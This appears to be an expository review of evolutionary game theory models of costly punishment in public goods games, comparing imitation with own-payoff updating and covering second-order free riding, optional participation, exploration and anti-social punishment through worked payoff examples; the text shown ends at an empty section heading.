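# Costly punishment and cooperation in evolutionary games: imitating others versus updating from one's own payoffs

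## The games, the punishers and the two ways of changing strategy

Costly punishment means making oneself worse off in order to make someone else worse off. Evolutionary game theory is one of the main tools for working out when such punishment helps a group to cooperate, where cooperating means accepting a loss so that others benefit. García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, trace the theory to John Maynard Smith and George Price, who wanted to explain why fighting animals often hold back. The theory describes a population of players, each with a strategy, which is a way of acting in some game. A player's payoff depends on its own strategy and on the strategies of those it meets. Strategies that earn more tend to become more common, even if the players are not clever or far-sighted. In biology, the payoff is reproductive success and strategies spread through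 offspring. In models of human behaviour, the payoff is money or some other advantage, and strategies spread because players change their minds.

### Two social dilemmas

In the prisoner's dilemma, the standard two-player game, each player cooperates or defects without knowing what the other will do. *Evolutionary game theory* (Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez, 2009) uses a version in which each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator 0. Defecting therefore earns more whatever the other player does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), but two players who both defect for this reason earn 1 each, when they could have earned 3 each by cooperating.

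The exact payoffs can vary as long as they meet two conditions. T is the payoff to a lone defector, R to each player when both cooperate, P to each when both defect, and S to a lone cooperator. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) gives the conditions as T > R > P ≥ S and 2R > T + S. The second rules out games in which a pair would do at least as well by taking turns exploiting each other.

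The public goods game extends the same conflict to a group. Each of n players either puts 1 into a common pot or keeps it. The pot is multiplied by a synergy factor r and split equally among all n players, whether or not they contributed. If k players contribute, a defector's payoff is rk/n and a contributor's is rk/n − 1.

In a group of five with r = 3, a contribution of 1 becomes 3, which gives 0.6 to each member, including the contributor. The contributor is therefore 0.4 worse off, however many others contribute, while the other four members gain 2.4 between them. Each member earns 2 if all five contribute and 0 if nobody does. But if one member defects while the other four contribute, the defector earns 2.4 and the others earn 1.4 each, so every member of a fully cooperative group has a reason to stop contributing.

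This conflict exists whenever r lies between 1 and n. If r is above n, a contribution repays its own cost, and if r is below 1, the group loses by contributing. In *The Cooperation Ceiling*, Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026) describe the public goods game as a generalisation of the pairwise dilemmas to any number of players. For example, with two players and r = 1.5, the four payoffs are 0.75, 0.5, 0 and −0.25, which make the game a prisoner's dilemma.

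Group size does affect how well a player can target a defector by defecting in turn. In a two-player repeated prisoner's dilemma, this retaliation hurts only the defector. In a larger group, withholding a contribution lowers every other member's payoff by 0.6, so it hurts contributors as much as the defector. *When Punishment Pays* gives this as the reason reciprocity breaks down in larger groups. A fine avoids the problem because it can be imposed on the defector alone.

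### What punishment costs and who benefits

Peer punishment adds a second stage to the public goods game. Once the contributions are in, some players pay to fine those who gave nothing. The usual punisher is a punishing cooperator, who contributes and also fines defectors. A plain cooperator contributes and never punishes. Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues (2010), in *Punish, but not too hard*, also study punishing defectors, who contribute nothing themselves and yet pay to fine other defectors. (In pool punishment, by contrast, punishers pay into a fund before anyone has defected, and the fund does the fining.)

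Here, as in the model of Wang, Perc and Szolnoki (2024) in *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs*, a punisher pays a cost c for each defector in the group and fines each of them f. Suppose c = 0.3 and f = 1, and the group of five has two defectors, one plain cooperator and two punishing cooperators. The three contributions become 9, so each player's share is 1.8.

| Player | Share of the pot | Contribution | Fines | Cost of punishing | Payoff |
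|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defector (two in the group) | 1.8 | 0 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Plain cooperator (one) | 1.8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Punishing cooperator (two) | 1.8 | 1 | 0 | 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.2 |

Without the fines, the defectors would have earned 1.8 each and all three contributors 0.8. With them, defection earns the least of any strategy in the group, and a defector who had contributed instead would have earned 1.4. In general, contributing lowers a player's own payoff by a net 1 − r/n, here 0.4, but spares that player a fine of f from every punisher in the group, so one punisher with a fine of 1 is enough to make contributing worthwhile.

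But the plain cooperator comes out best. If the fines work and both defectors start to contribute, all five members earn 2. The plain cooperator gains 1.2, the same as if it had helped fund the fines, but has spent nothing on them. Deterrence is therefore a second public good, which punishers provide and the whole group enjoys. In the short run, punishing is even less rewarding than contributing, because a contribution of 1 immediately returns 0.6 to the contributor, while the 0.3 spent on a fine returns nothing until somebody changes behaviour.

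A contributor who benefits from punishment but leaves its cost to others is called a second-order free rider, to distinguish them from the defector, who is a first-order free rider. Either punishing cooperator in the example could raise their payoff from 0.2 to 0.8 by no longer punishing, and the remaining punisher would still make defection unprofitable. But if both stopped, there would be no fines and the defectors' payoff would return to 1.8. *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders* makes the general point that punishing non-contributors is itself a collective act and, like any other, is open to free riding.

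Some models also allow punishment of second-order free riders, but *Governing the Global Commons with Local Institutions* points out a practical obstacle. In a group without defectors, a punishing cooperator has nobody to punish and behaves exactly as a plain cooperator does, so a would-be punisher cannot tell them apart. Their payoffs are also identical, so nothing in the game favours punishing cooperators when everyone contributes.

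Published fines are not always directly comparable across studies. Helbing and colleagues divide both the fine and the cost by the number of other group members, which is four in a group of five. With a fine of 1, a defector in such a group loses 0.25 for each punisher present, compared with 1 in the table.

### Who earns more than I do, and what would pay me more

In the example, a single fine lowers the punisher's own payoff by 0.3 and the defector's by 1. The punisher therefore gains 0.7 relative to the defector but loses 0.3 relative to a plain cooperator. The update rule, by which players change strategy between rounds, determines which of these three measures drives behaviour.

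Under imitation, a player may copy another player's strategy, usually because it has earned a higher payoff. Szabó and Fáth, in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, note that imitation rules differ in whom a player imitates and with what probability. A player may always copy the neighbour with the highest payoff, or pick one neighbour at random and copy only if that neighbour has a higher payoff. Under the widely used Fermi rule, the probability of copying rises smoothly with the payoff difference, so players sometimes copy a strategy that did worse. Imitation does not require a conscious decision. In the Moran process, a standard model of reproduction, a player with a high payoff is more likely to leave an offspring, which replaces another member of the population. Szabó and Fáth count this as a kind of imitation because the effect is the same as if the replaced player had copied the parent.

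Under own-payoff updating, a player revises its strategy based on what it has earned or could expect to earn, without copying others. It may choose the strategy with the highest payoff against what the others are doing now (best response), switch when its payoff falls below an aspiration level, or keep updating an estimate of each action's value (Q-learning). Foster and colleagues call imitation "extrinsic" and own-payoff updating "intrinsic", and Zheng and colleagues likewise contrast looking outward with introspection.

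An imitator compares its payoff with what others earn, while an own-payoff updater compares it with what it would earn by changing strategy. These comparisons can lead to different choices. If one of the two punishers in the earlier group of five stops punishing, each defector pays one fine and earns 0.8. The two plain cooperators also earn 0.8, and the remaining punisher earns 0.2. A defector that imitates has no reason to change, because nobody in the group earns more than it does. A defector that updates from its own payoffs has a reason to start contributing, because its contribution would add 0.6 to its share and spare it the fine, raising its payoff to 1.4.

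A punisher that imitates others sees plain cooperators earning 0.8, and one that updates from its own payoffs would also earn 0.8 by becoming a plain cooperator. Neither way of changing strategy gives it a reason to keep punishing.

The disagreement over the defector comes from comparing payoffs within a single group, where the defector benefits from the others' contributions but makes none that would benefit them. If players instead compare average payoffs over many randomly drawn groups in a very large population, the strategy that earns more for others is also the one a player would earn more by adopting, provided that the players are alike. Foster and colleagues consider populations in which players differ in wealth or in the costs they face, so a strategy that works well for one player may not suit another who copies it.

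Two further differences remain even among identical players. Imitation can only spread strategies that somebody is already using. If the last punisher in a population gives up, no amount of copying will bring punishment back, while a player choosing a best response could in principle take it up again. Modellers often get round this by adding exploration, a small chance that a player picks a strategy at random regardless of payoff. (Biologists would call it mutation.)

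The other difference is what players have to know. An imitator has to see what others do and, under most rules, what they earn. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021) adds that a strategy in a repeated game can be hard to copy even for someone who watches it in use, because it is a plan for many situations and an observer sees only a few of them. A player with an aspiration level needs to know little more than its own payoff, but a player using best response has to know what the others are currently doing and which options are open to it.

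Some rules combine the two families. In the "win-stay-lose-shift" rules that Szabó and Fáth describe, a player keeps a strategy whose payoff has been high enough and drops one whose payoff has not. If the player then chooses a new strategy at random, the rule is a case of own-payoff updating. If the player copies a neighbour instead, the rule is a mixture, because dissatisfaction with one's own payoff prompts the change but the new strategy comes from someone else.

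"Strategy updating" and similar terms are used both for rules in which players copy others and for rules in which they don't. *Aspiration Dynamics of Multi-player Games in Finite Populations* (2014) uses "strategy-update dynamics" for a rule based on aspiration levels, without copying. In *Asymmetric Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma on BA Scale-Free Network* (2024), the section headed "Strategy Updating Method" describes comparing payoffs with a random neighbour and copying under the Fermi rule. Szabó and Fáth use "strategy update rules" for all such rules, including imitation. Below, "update rule" means any rule for changing strategy, "imitation" means a rule that copies another player, and "own-payoff updating" means a rule that involves no copying and relies on the player's own past or expected payoffs.

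### Who meets whom

In a well-mixed population, everyone is equally likely to meet anyone else, and each group of five is drawn afresh at random. As Roca and colleagues point out, each player then in effect faces the population average, which makes the mathematics much simpler. Random mixing is a strong assumption about large societies, where most people deal repeatedly with the same few others.

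The usual alternative is a square lattice, a grid with one player on each site. Every player has four fixed neighbours, above, below, left and right. Opposite edges are joined, so players at the edge have four neighbours too. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player plays against its four neighbours. In the public goods game of Helbing and colleagues, each player belongs to five overlapping groups of five, one centred on itself and one on each neighbour, and its payoff is the total from all five. These groups include twelve other players in total, but a player can copy only its four neighbours. Helbing and colleagues simulated lattices with 400 to 3,000 sites along each side.

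A lattice thus restricts both whom imitators play with and whom they can learn from. Players who update from their own payoffs do not learn from others, so the lattice restricts only whom they play with.

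## Imitation in a well-mixed population and the second-order free rider

Under the Fermi rule, one step of imitation goes as follows. Pick two players at random: a focal player, who may change strategy, and a model, whom the focal player may copy. Each has a payoff from playing in a group of five, usually not the same group. The focal player copies the model with probability

1 / (1 + exp[(own payoff − model's payoff) / K])

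The probability of copying is one half when the payoffs are equal. In the earlier group of five, a punishing cooperator earned 0.2 and a plain cooperator 0.8. With K = 0.5, the value Helbing and colleagues used, the punisher copies the plain cooperator with probability 0.77, and the plain cooperator copies the punisher with probability 0.23. With K = 0.1 the probabilities are 0.998 and 0.002, and with K = 10 they are 0.515 and 0.485.

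K therefore sets how much payoffs matter. Traulsen treats it as a temperature in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*. When it is high, strategies drift almost at random, and when it is low, players nearly always copy whoever earns more. (Foster and colleagues write β for 1/K.) *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008) notes that as K approaches zero, only the order of the payoffs matters, so a lead of 0.01 has the same effect as a lead of 10.

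### From copying to the replicator equation

In a large population, the luck of individual draws averages out. Suppose a share x of the players are punishing cooperators and the rest are defectors. A comparison can change the mix only if it pairs one with the other. The chance of drawing a defector as the focal player and a punisher as the model is x(1 − x), and the chance of the reverse is the same. So the punishers' share changes at a rate of x(1 − x) times the difference between the two copying probabilities. If that difference is proportional to the payoff gap, the result is the replicator equation, apart from a constant that sets the speed:

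dx/dt = x(1 − x) × (punishers' average payoff − defectors' average payoff)

With more than two strategies, a strategy's share of the population grows when its average payoff is above the population average and shrinks when it is below, at a rate proportional to the difference.

Fontanari (2024), in *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation*, proves the link between imitation and the replicator equation for a rule under which players copy only those who earn more, with a probability proportional to the difference in payoffs. Players can compare their earnings from a single game without knowing anyone's average payoff, because the leads that punishers and defectors gain by luck offset each other, leaving the difference between their average payoffs.

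Under the Fermi rule, the difference between the two copying probabilities is tanh(gap/2K), which is nearly proportional to the payoff gap when the gap is small but levels off when it is large. Both Fontanari and *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (2010) note that the rule therefore does not lead exactly to the replicator equation. This matters little for a contest between two strategies, provided that players compare average payoffs, because tanh has the same sign as the gap, so the same strategy grows but at a different speed.

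### Punishers against defectors

In a population of only punishing cooperators and defectors, with n = 5, r = 3, c = 0.3 and f = 1 as before, each player has four co-players, m of whom are punishers. A punisher receives 0.6(m + 1) from the pot, contributes 1 and spends 0.3 on each of the 4 − m defectors, for a payoff of 0.9m − 1.6. A defector receives 0.6m and pays m in fines, for a payoff of −0.4m. The punisher's payoff minus the defector's is therefore 1.3m − 1.6.

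| Punishers among the four others | Punisher's payoff | Defector's payoff | Punisher's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.6 | 0 | −1.6 |
| 1 | −0.7 | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| 2 | 0.2 | −0.8 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.1 | −1.2 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 2.0 | −1.6 | 3.6 |

Each extra punisher widens the gap by 1.3 because it fines a defector 1 and means the other punishers pay to punish one fewer defector.

If punishers make up a share x of the population, m averages 4x and their average lead is 5.2x − 1.6, which is zero when x is about 31%. Punishers earn more above that share and spread until defectors are gone, but they die out below it. The threshold does not depend much on the copying rule. When players compare payoffs from single groups, it is about 31% under the Fermi rule with K = 0.5 and about 30% if they always copy the better earner.

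In general, the threshold is [1 − r/n + (n − 1)c] / [(n − 1)(f + c)]. Raising the fine to 3 lowers it to 12%, and raising it to 10 lowers it to 4%, but no fine brings it to zero. Making punishment free doesn't bring it to zero either. With c = 0 and a fine of 1, the threshold is 10%, because a contributor still gives up 0.4 and most defectors never meet a punisher when punishers are very rare.

Imitation can therefore keep punishers common once they are common, at least against defectors, but it doesn't help them spread when they are rare. A single punisher among defectors earns −1.6 while almost everyone else earns 0, so nobody is likely to copy it. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010), in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, make this objection to models in which punishers act regardless of how many others will join them. They argue that people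 instead punish free riders together when doing so is cost-effective. In a small population, punishers might also pass the threshold by chance. Seven punishers would be enough in a population of 20, though the first six would be at a disadvantage until the seventh appeared.

### Adding plain cooperators

Punishment can also be hard to keep common once some contributors stop punishing. These plain cooperators save 0.3 for every defector in their group, so if defectors make up a share z of the population, their average payoff is 1.2z higher than that of punishing cooperators. The payoffs are equal only when there are no defectors.

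The population can now be drawn as a point in a triangle, with all punishing cooperators at one corner, all plain cooperators at another and all defectors at the third. On the side between plain cooperators and defectors, the point always moves towards defection, because defectors earn 0.4 more. On the side between punishers and defectors, it moves away from the 31% mark. On the side between punishers and plain cooperators, it does not move, because everyone earns 2.

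A rare defector on that cooperative side saves 0.4 by not contributing but loses an average of 4x to fines, where x is the fraction of the population that punishes, so it does worse than the contributors if x is above 10%. This threshold is well below 31% because punishers lose little when there are very few defectors to punish. Inside the triangle, a boundary runs from the 31% mark on one side to the 10% mark on the other. Defectors die out if the population starts on the punishers' side of this boundary and take over if it starts on the other side.

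From equal thirds, for instance, the replicator equation leads to a population of about 37% punishers and 63% plain cooperators, with no defectors. This seems to conflict with Helbing and colleagues, who write that defectors spread under random mixing even when some players punish. The results differ partly because Helbing and colleagues divide fines and costs by four. With a fine of 0.25 and a cost of 0.075, defectors would win from equal thirds at once.

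With the larger fines, the return to defection takes longer and depends partly on chance. When all players contribute, punishers and plain cooperators still copy each other with probability one half under the Fermi rule, so the share of punishers drifts and is equally likely to rise or fall. Occasionally a few defectors appear, by mistake or by experiment. While they last, punishing them lowers the punishers' payoffs but not those of plain cooperators, so the mix always shifts toward plain cooperators.

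Each such episode does little damage if punishers are common. Suppose 1% of the population turn to defection when half of the contributors punish. By the time the defectors have died out, the punishers' share has fallen from 50% to about 49.8%. From a starting share of 15%, it would fall to about 14.2%, because with fewer punishers the defectors take longer to disappear and cost more to fine. The losses grow as the share falls toward 10%. Below 10%, the next defectors to appear earn more than anyone else and spread until nobody contributes.

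Returning to cooperation is much harder, since punishers would have to make up 31% of a population of defectors before imitation favoured them. Models in which players can opt out of the game, or often explore at random, allow other ways to return. Drift is slow in a large population, so a mix with plenty of punishers could last a very long time before cooperation collapses if defectors seldom appear.

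### Early models of the problem

Theorists had identified most of this by 2001. *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* (Boyd and Richerson, 1992) considered punishers who may gain privately from punishing. *Why People Punish Defectors* (Henrich and Boyd, 2001) summarises the result that punishment can then spread when rare if the private gain exceeds the cost, but second-order free riding keeps it at a modest frequency.

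Boyd and Richerson also examined punishers who punish anyone who fails to punish, anyone who fails to punish those non-punishers, and so on. This can stabilise both punishment and any behaviour the punishers enforce, useful or not, which is why the paper's title includes "anything else". Henrich and Boyd doubt that people really punish at so many levels, and call the endless series "a mathematical trick".

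Sigmund, Hauert and Nowak (2001), in *Reward and Punishment in Minigames*, reduced the problem to two players, each of whom can send the other a gift and can then fine the other for not sending one. Players switch strategy at a rate proportional to the payoff difference, which gives the replicator equation. In their main example, a gift costs 1 and is worth 3 to the recipient, and a fine costs the punisher 1 and the punished player 2. In a population of only punishers and defectors, punishers do better if they make up more than two-thirds of the population. A mixture of punishers and cooperators who don't punish resists defectors if at least half of the players punish.

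These values correspond to the 31% and 10% of the five-player example, and the outcome is the same. Each time a few defectors appear in a mixture that can resist them, selection removes them but leaves the mixture closer to the point where it can no longer resist. Sigmund and colleagues conclude that drift and repeated shocks eventually establish defection without punishment.

Their remedy is reputation, modelled as a small probability that a contributor finds out that the other player never punishes, and so keeps the gift. If this probability is 10%, a plain cooperator loses 0.3 on average in each encounter with a contributor, even when there are no defectors. Any probability above zero breaks the tie in the punishers' favour. Defection without punishment remains stable too, so reputation protects punishers once they are common but does not explain how they became common. The remedy also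 suits pairs better than groups, since a player in a public goods game who withholds a contribution because of one known non-punisher harms the group's punishers as well.

A norm can also penalize non-punishers through their reputations. Yu, Chen and Li (2011), in *Social Norm, Costly Punishment and the Evolution to Cooperation*, studied pairs in which one player can help, ignore or punish the other, depending on the other's reputation. Cooperation took over from a wider range of starting points when punishment was possible. The range was wider still under a norm that gave a bad reputation to anyone who ignored a player with a bad reputation instead of punishing them.

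Henrich and Boyd changed the copying rule instead. Their players mostly copy those who earn more, but also give some weight to conformity, or copying whatever most people do. To sustain contributions without punishment, conformity would need more than half of the total weight, which they consider implausible because useful new practices could then never spread. Sustaining punishment takes far less conformity because, when nearly everyone contributes, punishers have only occasional mistakes to punish and so earn only slightly less than plain cooperators. If contributors fail to contribute by mistake 5% of the time, and punishing reduces the punisher's payoff by 30% as much as it reduces the target's, conformity needs a weight of only about 1.5%.

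If players also punish those who fail to punish, each further level of punishment is needed less often and puts punishers at a smaller disadvantage. Conformity, however weak, therefore stabilises punishment at some level, which makes punishment pay at every level below, so the series can stop after a finite number of levels. But conformity supports any majority, including a majority of defectors who never punish. In Henrich and Boyd's model, chance must therefore first make punishers common in one group, and competition between groups must then spread the practice.

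### Sharing the duty to punish

*Probabilistic sharing solves the problem of costly punishment* (Chen, Szolnoki and Perc, 2014) studies a model in which all contributors share the work of punishing. Players have only two strategies, contributing and defecting. After the contributions are made, each contributor has a probability p of having to punish in that group. If there is at least one punisher, every defector pays a fine f, which does not increase with the number of punishers. The punishers split a cost equal to the total fines, so a lone punisher who fines four defectors 1 each pays 4, compared with 1.2 in the earlier example.

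If a share x of the population contribute, the average contributor earns more than the average defector by

r/n − 1 + f × [1 − (1 − px)^(n−1)] × (2x − 1)/x

The square bracket is the chance that a defector has a punisher in its group. The factor (2x − 1)/x arises because punishers lose exactly as much in total by punishing as defectors lose by being punished. The average contributor therefore loses less from punishment than the average defector only if contributors outnumber defectors, so contributors always need to start as more than half of the population.

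With n = 5, r = 3, f = 1 and p = 0.5, contributors must make up about 67% of the population at the start. The population moves to full contribution above that threshold and to full defection below it. If p is below about 12%, defection takes over from any mixed starting point, because too few defectors meet a punisher. Chen and colleagues describe this as a coordination game, in which contributing earns more than defecting only if enough others contribute.

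The contest between punishing cooperators and defectors already had that form, with a lower threshold. Sharing makes a difference because no contributor can be a permanent second-order free rider. Anyone who copies a contributor takes on the same chance of having to punish, so the population has no separate strategy of plain cooperation to drift towards. Randomness gives no advantage under random mixing. If every contributor always punishes (p = 1), the threshold is about 63%, slightly better than with p = 0.5.

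The paper's title, which says that sharing "solves" the problem, is therefore too strong unless something outside the game makes people take their turn. If p could differ between players, a contributor with a p of 0.4 would earn more than one with a p of 0.5 whenever there were defectors to punish, and the same when there were none. Imitation would then reduce the willingness to punish just as it reduces the number of punishers. Chen and colleagues ran a related comparison on a lattice, with r = 3.6 and a fine of 1. Contributors who took turns at punishing, whether at random or in alternate rounds, eliminated the defectors. When half of the contributors were instead permanent punishers and half permanent plain cooperators, and players could switch only by imitation, the defectors won.

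## Opting out, random exploration and anti-social punishment under imitation

In a well-mixed population of imitators, punishers lose to defectors while they are rare, and once everyone contributes, plain cooperators can replace them by drift. Optional participation and frequent exploration can help rare punishers overcome defectors, at least while nobody punishes contributors. A tendency to copy the majority can counter the drift.

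### Staying out of the game

In *Via Freedom to Coercion*, Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues (2007) let players decline to take part. An abstainer, often called a loner, earns a fixed payoff, here 1, which is more than the 0 each player earns in a group of defectors and less than the 2 each earns in a group of contributors. A random draw still picks five players, but only those willing to play share the pot. A willing player left without a partner also earns 1.

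Without punishment, this option sets up a cycle. When defectors are common, there are few contributors to exploit, so abstainers earn more and spread. Once most players abstain, the groups that do form are small, and in a small group contributors can get back more than they put in. With r = 3, each unit contributed returns 1.5 to the contributor in a group of two, 1 in a group of three and 0.75 in a group of four. If 90% of a large population abstain, a contributor earns on average 0.14 more than a defector. Contributors keep earning more until the abstainers' share falls to about 46%. Groups are then large enough for defectors to earn more, and the cycle restarts.

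Punishers invade when abstainers are common. A lone punisher among defectors has four players to fine, but a lone punisher among abstainers has none and earns 1 like everyone else. Once a second contributor appears, the two can meet and earn 2 each. Plain cooperators can invade in the same way, but if they do so first, defectors soon replace them. If punishers invade first, defectors can't follow, and the cycle stops until drift replaces the punishers with plain cooperators.

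Hauert and colleagues calculated the odds for a population of 100 with the usual values (n = 5, r = 3, c = 0.3, f = 1). In their model, players are more likely to copy those with higher payoffs, and exploration is so rare that each new strategy either spreads to the whole population or dies out before the next one appears.

| Current population | Newcomer | Chance that the newcomer's strategy takes over |
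|---|---|---|
| Plain cooperators | Defector | 8% |
| Defectors | Abstainer | 25% |
| Abstainers | Plain cooperator or punisher | 7% for either |
| Punishers | Plain cooperator | 1% |

The 1% is due to drift, since one player in 100 has a one in 100 chance of taking over the population by luck alone. Because this step is by far the slowest, the population consists of punishers 72% of the time, plain cooperators 14%, abstainers 9% and defectors 5%. If nobody can punish, it consists of abstainers 48% of the time, cooperators 39% and defectors 13%. If nobody can abstain, it consists of defectors almost all the time, even when punishment is available.

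Making punishers stricter doesn't help. If they also fine abstainers, the share of time they dominate the population falls from 72% to 40%, because a lone punisher among abstainers then has to pay to fine them, which cuts its chance of taking over from 7% to 0.5%. Fining plain cooperators for failing to punish makes little difference, because with rare exploration the population seldom contains punishers, plain cooperators and defectors at the same time.

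The result depends on the population being finite. Traulsen, Hauert and colleagues (2009), in *Exploration dynamics in evolutionary games*, note that in an infinitely large population the starting point determines whether the outcome is an endless cycle without punishers or a mixture of punishers and plain cooperators. Chance carries a finite population out of the cycle.

It also depends on how strongly payoffs affect copying. Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues (2007), in *The Emergence of Altruistic Punishment*, an earlier version of the 2007 paper, give a condition under which punishers dominate even a compulsory game when payoffs have only a slight influence on whom players copy:

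3(n − r) < n(n − 1)(f − c)

In the running example, the left side is 6 and the right side is 14, so the condition holds. Compulsory participation keeps punishers out only if players respond strongly enough to payoffs.

The option to abstain can help institutions as well as individual punishers. *The take-it-or-leave-it option allows small penalties to overcome social dilemmas* reports that institutions can fine free riders at much lower cost when participation is voluntary.

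### Rare and frequent exploration

Traulsen and colleagues use a stricter copying rule, under which a player always copies another player who earns more and never one who earns less. If exploration is also rare, the long-run result depends only on the population size M and is easy to calculate. Defectors are certain to replace plain cooperators, and abstainers are certain to replace defectors. Among abstainers, a lone contributor is equally likely to disappear or to be joined by a second contributor, after which contributors take over. Punishers and plain cooperators replace each other with probability 1/M.

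When these moves balance, the population spends equal time with plain cooperators, defectors and abstainers, and M/2 + 1 times as long with punishers as with any one of those. The punishers' share of the time is therefore (M + 2)/(M + 8), or 94% in a population of 100. The size of the fine, its cost and the synergy factor don't appear in the formula, because only the order of the payoffs matters.

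The formula assumes that abstainers are as ready to try something new as anyone else. García and Traulsen (2012) point out in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation* that abstainers may be reluctant to give up a safe income for a risky game. If they try joining only a hundredth as often, the same calculation for 100 players has punishers prevailing 33% of the time and abstainers 65%. The population can still move from abstaining to punishing, but it takes longer to do so.

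Frequent exploration keeps all strategies present all the time, which changes the outcome. Traulsen and colleagues simulated a compulsory game with 100 players across a wide range of exploration rates. Defectors dominated when exploration was rare, but plain cooperators became the most common type once players chose at random in more than about a fifth of updates.

The extreme case, in which players always choose at random, shows why. Plain cooperators, punishers and defectors each make up a third of the population, so a player's four co-players include 2.67 contributors on average, whose contributions are worth 1.6 to each group member.

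| Player | From others' contributions | Net cost of contributing | Fines paid | Cost of punishing | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cooperator | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Punishing cooperator | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Defector | 1.6 | 0 | 1.33 | 0 | 0.27 |

The two kinds of contributor earn 1.0 on average, 0.73 more than a defector. Adding even a little imitation to this random choice therefore favours contributing. Imitation also favours plain cooperators over punishers, but random choice keeps replacing the punishers that imitation removes. In the simulations, cooperation depended on punishers even though they were barely more common than defectors. Allowing players to abstain made almost no difference at high exploration rates.

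Traulsen and colleagues argue that such rates are realistic for people because about 20% of participants contribute in compulsory experiments without punishment, where defecting always earns more. But those participants may contribute because they want to, rather than because they are exploring at random. Their behaviour is poor evidence for a steady supply of punishers unless they would try punishing just as readily.

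### When contributors can be fined too

None of these models allows anti-social punishment, which is aimed at contributors, but it does occur in experiments. *The Evolution of Antisocial Punishment in Optional Public Goods Games* (Rand and Nowak, 2011) reanalysed the first round of an experiment run in 16 cities, when punishment could not yet be retaliation. In five of the cities, people punished those who had given at least as much as themselves about as often as those who had given less, with no statistically significant difference.

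*Punishment does not promote cooperation under exploration dynamics* (Hauser, Nowak and Rand, 2014) added the missing strategies to the exploration model. A player contributes or defects, punishes contributors or doesn't, and punishes defectors or doesn't, which makes eight strategies. If all eight are equally common, half the population punishes defectors and half punishes contributors. Players then lose an average of 2 to fines, whether they contribute or defect, and an average of 0.6 to punishing others.

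A contributor's average payoff is −1.8 and a defector's is −1.4. Without any punishment they would be 0.8 and 1.2. Punishment has cost everyone 2.6 and left the contributors' disadvantage at exactly 0.4. (Hauser and colleagues compare contributors with the whole population instead of with defectors, which halves this figure to 0.2.)

Their simulations extend the result to less extreme exploration. In a population of 100, contributors did no better with all eight strategies available than without punishment, across a wide range of exploration rates. This held when the strength of selection was changed a hundredfold, which they tested at a fairly high exploration rate. Selection also worked against punishment. Strategies that punish defectors never made up more than half of the population, the share expected by chance, and neither did strategies that punish contributors.

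The exact cancellation depends on the assumption that players are equally likely to try either kind of punishment. Suppose instead that a share p of players punish defectors and a share a punish contributors, with each habit as common among contributors as among defectors. In the running example, the contributors' lead is then 4(p − a) − 0.4, so they earn more whenever p exceeds a by more than ten percentage points. If half of the players punish defectors, contributors still earn more as long as fewer than 40% of players punish contributors. At these values, anti-social punishment therefore has to be nearly as common as punishment of defectors to undo the benefit, as it was in some of the 16 cities but not in most.

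### Abstainers who punish

When exploration is rare, an equal supply of every strategy no longer explains the outcome, because most newcomers disappear. Rand and Nowak studied this case in the optional game with all 24 strategies, each combining one of three actions (contribute, defect or abstain) with a choice of whether to punish players who take each action. They averaged the results over 100,000 random sets of payoff values in a population of 100.

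| Punishment available | Time spent contributing |
|---|---|
| None | 34% |
| Only contributors punishing defectors | 87% |
| All 24 strategies | 34% |

With the full set of strategies, players at each stage of the old cycle can keep out the strategy that would have replaced them. Contributors who punish defectors still keep defectors out, defectors who punish abstainers keep abstainers out, and abstainers who punish contributors keep contributors out. These three strategies were the most common, each making up between 20% and 22% of the time. About four-fifths of the players who punished contributors were abstainers.

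Larger fines don't restore cooperation, because they help every strategy resist invasion. In the few cases where contributors prevailed more than 65% of the time, the synergy factor was high and the average fine was only 0.11, compared with 7.45 across all cases. In a compulsory game with the full set of strategies, contributing was never favoured, and defectors who punish contributors were always the most common type.

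Some players stay out of a joint project and then pay to punish the people who ran it. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025) compares these abstainers to a public that declines to defend democratic institutions and penalises those who do.

Rand and Nowak looked for such people in two online experiments, in which participants could take 50 cents instead of joining a group of four. In the first, with 73 participants facing this choice, those who opted out later gave about 20 of their 40 cents in a compulsory game, while the others gave about 31. In the second, with 196 participants, those who had opted out played a compulsory game and spent about twice as much as the others on punishing people who gave at least as much as they did.

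Pancotto, Righi and Takács (2023) found otherwise in two experiments with a more varied pool of participants. Low contributors did most of the anti-social punishment, and abstainers were not responsible for it. Punishment was also more effective in the compulsory game than in the optional one, so the results don't support the idea that freedom to leave makes punishment work better. However, short experiments can't test claims about which strategies spread in the long run.

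García and Traulsen (2012), in *Leaving the loners alone*, replied to Rand and Nowak with a model in which abstainers neither punish nor receive punishment, though defectors may still punish contributors. When exploration is rare, exempting abstainers is enough to restore cooperation. Defectors can no longer use punishment to keep abstainers out, nor can abstainers use it to keep contributors out, so the population can again move from defection to abstention, then to contribution and punishment. The finding that low contributors do most of the anti-social punishing makes the restriction on abstainers easier to defend.

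The repair fails when exploration is frequent. Hauser and colleagues tested it with nine strategies, four for contributors, four for defectors and one for abstainers. If all nine are equally common, each participant loses about 2.3 on average to fines and the cost of punishing, while abstainers keep their full payoff of 1. Punishment then makes contributing less attractive. With all 24 strategies, contributors did badly at every exploration rate in the simulations.

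In their 2025 review of strategy choice, García and Traulsen draw a general rule from cases like this that a model should include all strategies of the same complexity, so that selection removes the ones that don't matter. They present it as a check on small models, not a reason to abandon them. The check undermines the four-strategy model of peer punishment, because that model's success comes largely from its restrictions on who may punish whom.

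### Punishment pools that players can see

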